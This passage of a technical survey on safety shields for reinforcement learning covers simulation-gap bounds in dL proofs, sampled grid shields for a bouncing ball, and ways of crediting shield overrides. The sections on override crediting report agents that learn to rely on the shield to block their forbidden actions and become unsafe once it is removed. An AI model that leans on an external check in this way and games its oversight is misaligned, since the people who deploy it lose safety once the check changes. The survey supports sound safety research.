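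### Adding the gap to a dL model

The link from a simulation-gap function to dL is an inference, since none of the three papers makes it. Take the toy car's model for a robot on a line with a wall at zero and a top speed of `V`. If the simulator's position differs from the model's by at most `γ` after a step of `T` seconds, a constant disturbance of up to `D = γ/T` in the speed covers every possible result:

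```
Ctrl  =  v := *; ?(−V ≤ v ≤ V); ?(p + T·(v − D) > 0)
Dist  =  d := *; ?(−D ≤ d ≤ D)
Plant =  t := 0; {p' = v + d, t' = 1 & t ≤ T}
```

Each cycle runs `Ctrl; Dist; Plant`. The new test assumes that the disturbance pushes the robot towards the wall for the whole step, so it permits only speeds above `D − p/T`. With the Mecanum robot's step of 0.3 seconds and top speed of 1 m/s, the permitted speeds in m/s are:

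| Distance from the wall | No gap | Gap of 0.06 m | Gap of 0.31 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 m | Above −0.5 | Above −0.3 | Above 0.53 |
| 0.03 m | Above −0.1 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.93 |
| 0.003 m | Above −0.01 | Above 0.19 | None |

Standing still is no longer always permitted, so the robot's new fallback is to drive away from the wall at full speed.

The user has to redo the safety proof and the proof that a permitted action always exists. The safety proof works as it did for the toy car, with the worst-case speed `v − D` in place of `v`. For the second proof, full speed away from the wall passes the test at every positive `p` only if `V ≥ D`. With a gap of 0.31 metres, `D` is about 1.03 m/s and this proof fails, because the disturbance can push the robot towards the wall faster than the robot can drive away.

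The model monitor must also allow for the disturbance, as Mitsch and Platzer describe for wheel slip. Their safety proof requires that the invariant not contain the disturbed quantity. The invariant here contains only `p`, `T` and constants, so it meets this condition.

The user must also measure the gap against the plant's exact solution. On a line, the robot's model matches the plant. But the TurtleBot and pendulum models use Euler steps, so a gap measured against them leaves out the error from approximating the differential equation with those steps.

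*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* takes a closely related step in dL. In one of its models, slippery ground may weaken acceleration and braking to a fraction `Δ` of the commanded value. The controller assumes full acceleration but only the weakest braking, so the stopping distance grows from `v²/(2b)` to `v²/(2bΔ)`, which is twice as long if the robot can count on only half its braking power. The researchers proved this model safe separately in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X. They note that the intervals bounding such disturbances may come from measurements, and that if an interval holds only with some probability, the proof gives a probability of safety instead of a guarantee.

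A neural gap function would be hard to use in such a proof. The Mecanum robot's networks have 400 hidden units each, too many to write into a controller's test and reason about in the prover. The user would probably replace them with their largest value, which loses the advantage of a bound that varies with the state. Unlike Feng and colleagues' bounds, this value would also stay fixed during operation.

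### Sampling costs and the physical robot

The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of variables, since halving the distance between samples doubles their number in every dimension. The 2026 TurtleBot has only three state variables, but its sampling distance of 0.017 requires at least 4.9 million states. Testing 441 inputs in each state, with 1,000 repetitions per input, would take more than two trillion simulator runs. Data collection took 8.7 hours, so the team must have sampled fewer states than the theorem requires or used a shortcut, perhaps by assuming that the robot moves the same way everywhere on a flat floor. The paper doesn't give the number of states sampled.

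The Lipschitz constants are another weak point. Sangeerth and colleagues (2024) describe the guarantee as 100% correct, but they estimate the constants from a finite number of samples. An estimate can miss a small region where the gap changes quickly, such as a slippery patch between two sample points. When a wheel hits a kerb, the speed may change so abruptly that no finite constant exists. The 2026 method also estimates the variance from data, then multiplies it by ten to be cautious.

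Even a correct bound describes only the simulator. All three papers assume that the simulator closely resembles the physical system, and none of them tests a physical robot. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measured the gap on hardware by comparing a simple model with wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech, and with a four-legged robot. For the four-legged robot, a state mapping reduced the full state to position and heading, and the walking controller served as the action mapping.

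Their gap is a single number, the largest difference in a random sample. For the Robotarium, 600 samples gave a gap of 0.198, which combines metres and radians. With 95% confidence, at least 99.5% of steps drawn in the same way stay within it. For the four-legged robot, the corresponding figure from 100 samples is 97%. The team then tested controllers in simulation with random disturbances up to the size of the gap. On the robots themselves, the controllers succeeded in all 40 further runs in the Robotarium and all 10 with the four-legged robot.

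This method doesn't require Lipschitz constants or assume that the simulator is accurate. But it doesn't guarantee that every step stays within the gap, so the small chances of exceeding it add up over a long run. The percentages also apply only to states and inputs drawn from the same distribution as the samples, and a learning agent may mostly encounter different ones.

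## A bouncing ball: how a shield changes what the policy learns

A simulation-gap function measures how far a simulator departs from a separately written model. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) calculate the shield from simulated transitions instead of using a hand-written invariant or proof, so they give up the formal guarantee. They also found a large difference between agents that trained with the shield and agents that received it only after training.

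### Keeping a ball in play

The main example is a ball with height `p` and velocity `v`. In the air it follows `p' = v, v' = −9.81`. It starts at rest, 7 to 10 metres above the ground, and each bounce takes away a random 3% to 15% of its speed. Every tenth of a second, a player either hits the ball or waits. A hit loses the player one point and works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. It drives the ball downwards, so a ball rising at 5 m/s comes back down at 8.5 to 9 m/s. The player has to keep the ball bouncing for 120 seconds with as few hits as possible, and fails if the ball is ever within a centimetre of the ground while moving at 1 m/s or less.

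The ball can become impossible to save long before it is dead. If it drops from 7 metres and loses the full 15% of its speed at each bounce, it rises to 5.06 metres after the first bounce and 3.65 metres after the second. After that, no hit can reach it, so the shield has to force a hit while the ball still rises above 4 metres.

An agent without a shield learned to use about 48 hits in 120 seconds. It received a penalty of 1,000 points whenever the ball died, but its strategy was still unsafe.

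### From simulated steps to a shield

Brorholt and colleagues divide the possible heights and velocities into small square cells. Their finest grid for the ball has steps of 0.01 and 3.6 million cells. The calculation then works as follows:

1. For each cell and each action, find all the cells where the ball might be a tenth of a second later.
2. Mark every cell that contains a dead state as unsafe.
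3. Mark a cell as unsafe if each of its actions could lead to an unsafe cell. Repeat this step until nothing changes.

The shield permits an action if all the cells it could lead to are safe. If waiting could lead to either a safe or an unsafe cell, and hitting leads only to safe ones, the player has to hit. Like CESAR's calculation for the train, this calculation treats the problem as a game against an opponent who picks the worst outcome. Here the number of cells is finite, so the calculation always ends.

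The first step is difficult because a cell contains infinitely many states. For the ball, an exact answer requires quantifier elimination, the same slow step that limits CESAR. For systems whose equations contain sines and cosines, no algorithm can always find the exact answer. Brorholt and colleagues instead simulate the ball from a few evenly spaced points in each cell. Four points per dimension means 16 simulations per cell and action. For random effects, they either sample the possible values evenly or use the worst one, such as the bounce that loses the most speed.

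### What sampling gives up

The shield would be provably safe if the first step found every reachable cell, but sampling can miss some. Suppose an action leads to an unsafe cell from 1% of the states in a cell, and all 16 sampled points lie in the other 99%. The shield then permits that action throughout the cell.

In a test with 100 million random states, three points per dimension captured more than 99% of the transitions. Most of the missed transitions are harmless, because a missed cell is often as safe as its neighbours. This matters because a 120-second run contains 1,200 decisions, so a miss rate of even 1% would be too high if every miss caused a failure.

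To test the finished shields, Brorholt and colleagues used an agent that acts at random, since a trained agent might seldom propose anything dangerous. With grid steps of 0.02 and two points per dimension, they found an unsafe run. With four or more points, they found none in a million episodes. A million safe episodes show, with 99% confidence, that fewer than about five in a million would fail. (The published figure for the ball is one in a million, which would take several million episodes.)

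Such a test reveals little about the calculation behind a shield, as a voltage converter example shows. On a coarse grid, sampling two points per dimension produced a shield that passed the test. With three or four points, the calculation found more transitions and classified the starting state as unsafe, so the first shield existed only because the sampling had missed transitions. That shield may still be safe, since a coarse grid exaggerates the danger by treating all the states in a cell alike, but neither the test nor the grid can establish whether it is.

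JuliaReach, a tool that calculates guaranteed outer limits on where the ball can go, took 41 hours to process a grid that took 19 minutes with four-point sampling. The two shields were largely the same, but JuliaReach's was slightly more conservative.

A dL proof needs no grid, because it reasons about all heights and velocities at once. For the ball in flight, one can define its energy per kilogram and calculate how it changes:

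```
e   =  9.81·p + v²/2
e'  =  9.81·v + v·(−9.81)  =  0
```

The energy stays constant until the ball meets the ground or the player. Someone would still have to combine this fact with the rules for bounces and hits into an invariant to prove that the player can keep the ball bouncing. The grid method automates this step, but its result covers only one set of numbers and a limited range of heights and speeds.

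Sampling does have an advantage for reinforcement learning. If the shield is computed from the simulator in which the agent trains, the shield and simulator use the same Euler steps and the same meaning for each action code. But any error in the simulator's model of the physical ball then affects both the shield and the agent. The 2023 experiments had this advantage only partly, because the sampling code was in Julia and the agents trained in a separate tool, Uppaal Stratego.

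### Fewer cells

*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024), from the same group, closed that gap and shrank the grid. It describes the ball by its energy and velocity instead of its height and velocity. Of these two, only velocity changes in flight, so the ball stays in the same row of cells until it bounces or the player hits it. If the ball is described by energy and height, the calculation marks every cell as unsafe, probably because those two values don't determine whether the ball is rising or falling.

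Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Uppaal Coshy*, built the whole method into the Uppaal toolset, so one simulator now serves both the shield and the agent. They also merge neighbouring cells that permit the same actions:

| Grid for the ball | Cells | Time to calculate | Regions after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height and velocity | 1,430,000 | 218 s | 2,972 |
| Energy and velocity | 1,300 | 5 s | 79 |

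The drawback of automation is that the new tool draws random outcomes from the simulator instead of working through them systematically, so it may miss rare ones. The user sets how many times to repeat each simulation.

The user also has to decide whether states outside the grid count as safe. The grid covers heights up to 11 metres and speeds up to 13 m/s, and a hard hit can push the ball beyond these limits. If the user declares the outside states safe, the shield permits such hits with no check of what happens next, but if the user declares them unsafe, it forbids hitting a fast ball.

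With the more permissive version, the trained agent hit the ball 34.6 times per 120 seconds on average and never lost it in 10,000 runs. An agent trained only to minimize hits, with no shield and no penalty, never hit the ball and lost it every time.

### Before or after the agent chooses

A shield can act before the agent's choice, by offering only permitted actions, or after it, by overriding a forbidden one. Either kind can be present throughout training or only once the agent is in use, which gives four combinations. Brorholt and colleagues compared two of them. Their "pre-shielded" agents chose among permitted actions from the start of training. Their "post-shielded" agents trained without a shield, and one was added afterwards to override any forbidden actions the finished policy chose.

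The pre-shielded agents did better overall. The most detailed figures are for a version of cruise control in which a car should follow another as closely as possible. When the post-shield overrode an action and several permitted ones remained, the team tried four ways of picking the substitute:

| Shield | Average cost | Average interventions |
|---|---|---|
| During training, agent chooses among permitted actions | 6,912 | None |
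| After training, random substitute | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| After training, substitute chosen to reduce interventions | 11,791 | 11.4 |
| After training, substitute chosen to reduce cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| After training, permitted action the agent rates highest | 11,493 | 14.6 |

Even the best post-shield had a 56% higher cost than the pre-shield. An agent trained without a shield may learn a plan that depends on forbidden actions, such as closing in fast and braking late. When a shield then blocks those actions, the agent ends up in situations where it has no good way to continue. Choosing a better substitute action helps only at the moment the shield intervenes.

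The pre-shielded agent learned a simpler strategy, and learned it faster, because it didn't spend time in states from which the ball was bound to stop bouncing. With a small penalty for unsafe behaviour, unshielded agents had the lowest costs but were unsafe. Larger penalties made them safer, but still not reliably safe.

The experiment can't separate the effect of when the shield is added from the effect of how it intervenes, because the two kinds of agent differ in both. It does show that adding a shield after training is a poor substitute for training with one. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same warning about shields added at deployment, which usually do nothing until the agent is about to take an unsafe action. The loss of reward depends on how often the shield has to intervene. On the simulated highway, where the leader rarely braked hard,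 a monitor added after training reduced the reward by only 5%.

Training with a shield doesn't guarantee a good policy either. Fulton and Platzer's cruise control agents also chose only among permitted actions, and mostly fell behind. A very strict shield can also rule out the best solutions. In a demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a simulated delivery drone had to fly past buildings in unpredictable wind. A shield that allowed no risk sent it on a long detour. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk of a collision within 20 steps let it fly between the buildings. Agents with these shields learned faster and earned more reward than agents with the strict shield or none.

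### Which action gets the reward?

A shield can easily offer only permitted actions when there are few actions to choose from and the learning algorithm accepts a list of forbidden ones. Otherwise the shield has to override the agent's choice, and the agent then learns from a step in which it proposed one action and the shield carried out another.

Könighofer and colleagues advise tying the reward to the action the shield chose, because otherwise an override breaks the link between an action and its consequences. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends that the critic, the part of the agent that estimates long-term reward, learn from the executed action. In the wrapper by Feng and colleagues, however, the agent's record and the reward are both tied to the proposed action.

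The ball shows what is at stake. Suppose it is rising past 4 metres for what would be the last time, so the shield forbids waiting. Whenever the agent proposes to wait, the shield hits the ball instead. A hit earns −1 and waiting earns 0. The agent starts with an estimate of 0 for both actions and, to keep the example simple, ignores later rewards. After it has proposed each action many times, its estimates depend on what it recorded:

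| What the agent records after an override | Estimate for waiting | Estimate for hitting | Choice without the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting, with the reward for waiting | 0 | −1 | Waits |
| Waiting, with the reward for hitting | −1 | −1 | Either |
| Hitting, with the reward for hitting | 0 | −1 | Waits |
| Waiting, with the reward for hitting and a penalty of 5 | −6 | −1 | Hits |

In the first row, the agent learns that proposing to wait carries no penalty, because its reward doesn't include the shield's hits, so it will leave all such hits to the shield. In the second row, it correctly learns that both proposals lead to a hit, so it has no reason to prefer either.

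The third row shows the result of following the advice to credit the executed action. The estimate for hitting is right, but the agent learns nothing about waiting, so the estimate for waiting stays at its starting value. If it had started at −10, the agent would have chosen to hit. In a neural network, the estimate would depend on what the network had learned in other states, where waiting is usually the better choice. An agent that sees only permitted actions also learns nothing about waiting in this state.

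The agent learns to avoid the forbidden action only with the penalty in the last row. VSRL substitutes random permitted actions for the same purpose, but this makes no difference here because only one permitted action remains.

The second row describes the agents in Feng and colleagues' train experiments better than the first, because the rewards in those experiments don't depend directly on the action. The learning algorithm's bonus for varied behaviour also encourages those agents to keep proposing both actions near the limit.

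### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, tests these ways of recording an override, along with three kinds of shield. Masking lets the agent choose only from permitted actions. Replacement swaps a forbidden action for a permitted one, chosen at random in the paper's main comparison. Projection swaps it for the closest permitted action. If the train may accelerate at no more than 0.92 m/s² and the agent proposes 2 m/s², projection reduces the acceleration to 0.92 m/s².

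They used two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone that moves in a vertical plane, and five learning set-ups with ten training runs each. All three shields prevented every safety violation. On the drone task, replacement earned the highest average reward, and the way of recording overrides mattered a great deal:

| What the agent recorded | Reward with replacement | Reward with projection |
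|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Better than with projection | Much lower than with replacement |
| Proposed action, with a penalty | Highest | Highest |
| Executed action | Lower than for the proposed action | Higher than for the proposed action |
| Both, with a penalty for the proposed action | Lower than for the proposed action | Higher than for the proposed action |

Crediting the executed action therefore doesn't suit every algorithm. Algorithms such as PPO assume that their training data come from the current policy. If the policy would hit the ball only 1% of the time but the shield forces a hit every time, recording those hits as the agent's own choices violates this assumption. A projected action is usually closer to what the policy would have done than a random replacement, which can be far from it. Algorithms such as Q-learning can learn from actions the policy didn't choose.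 Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend using a penalty where possible, and crediting the executed action only with algorithms like Q-learning.

The ranking of the three shields is less certain. Masking is simple for a short list of actions, but the team had to invent a version for continuous ones. This version scales the agent's range of actions to fit the permitted range. The two ranges must have the same centre, so for a train with a normal range of −4 to 4 m/s², a permitted range of −4 to 0.92 would shrink to −0.92 to 0.92 and exclude hard braking. Masking's weak results on the drone task may be due to this restriction more than to masking itself.

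Projection has a different problem, which Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call action aliasing. Proposals of 1, 2 and 4 m/s² all become 0.92 and earn the same reward, so the agent can't tell that 1 was nearly permitted and 4 was far off. They compared two ways of building projection into training:

- **In the environment.** The agent learns from its proposals and their rewards, as with Feng and colleagues' wrapper. The critic has to discover that all proposals above 0.92 are worth the same. Its estimate is only approximate, so it may still give the policy some direction, though not a reliable one.
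- **In the policy.** Projection becomes the last layer of the neural network, and training calculates how a change in the proposal would change the executed action. Raising the proposal from 2 to 2.1 changes nothing, so the agent gets no signal from that step at all.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable long-term reward is the same in both designs. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when projection was part of the policy, but with suitable corrections that design matched or outperformed the other in a range of tasks.

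One such correction is a penalty proportional to the distance between the proposed and the executed action. The penalty is then 0.08 times some constant for a proposal of 1 and 3.08 times that constant for a proposal of 4, so the agent learns which direction to move. A fixed penalty would be the same for both. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments, some with a physical quadrotor, in which proportional penalties worked better. In the older benchmark, by contrast, projection did poorly when agents learned only from their uncorrected proposals.

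### Taking the shield away

According to *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, the shield can be discarded once the agent has learned an optimal policy, though keeping it is useful if that policy has no safety guarantee of its own. A policy that is optimal with the shield can be unsafe without it. In the ball example, the shield makes the agent hit the ball whether it proposes to wait or to hit, so both policies can be optimal. Without the shield, the agent that proposes to wait loses the ball. Markgraf and colleagues describe an agent trained with projection in the environment as learning "an unsafe policy that acts in a safeguarded environment".

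A penalty reduces this dependence, but as with Qian and Mitsch's shaped rewards, the agent can still propose forbidden actions. The shield has also kept the agent out of dangerous states, so the agent has had no practice recovering from them.

Policies can also depend on a particular shield for their performance. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that changes as the software learns how the environment behaves. In one experiment, the reward dropped after the shield's first update, at about 1,000 episodes, then recovered as the agent adapted to the new restrictions. Feng and colleagues' adaptive shields change too, but their agents can see the current bounds and learn to act on them.

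*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) uses the shield to train the policy itself. The method applies to imitation learning, in which a policy copies recorded behaviour instead of exploring. Training alternates between steps that improve performance and steps that move the policy's proposed actions towards the permitted actions they are projected onto. Because these steps are separate, the designer doesn't have to weigh safety against performance in a single reward. The trained policy should propose fewer forbidden actions, but it learns this only for states in the recorded data, so the shield is still needed in other states.
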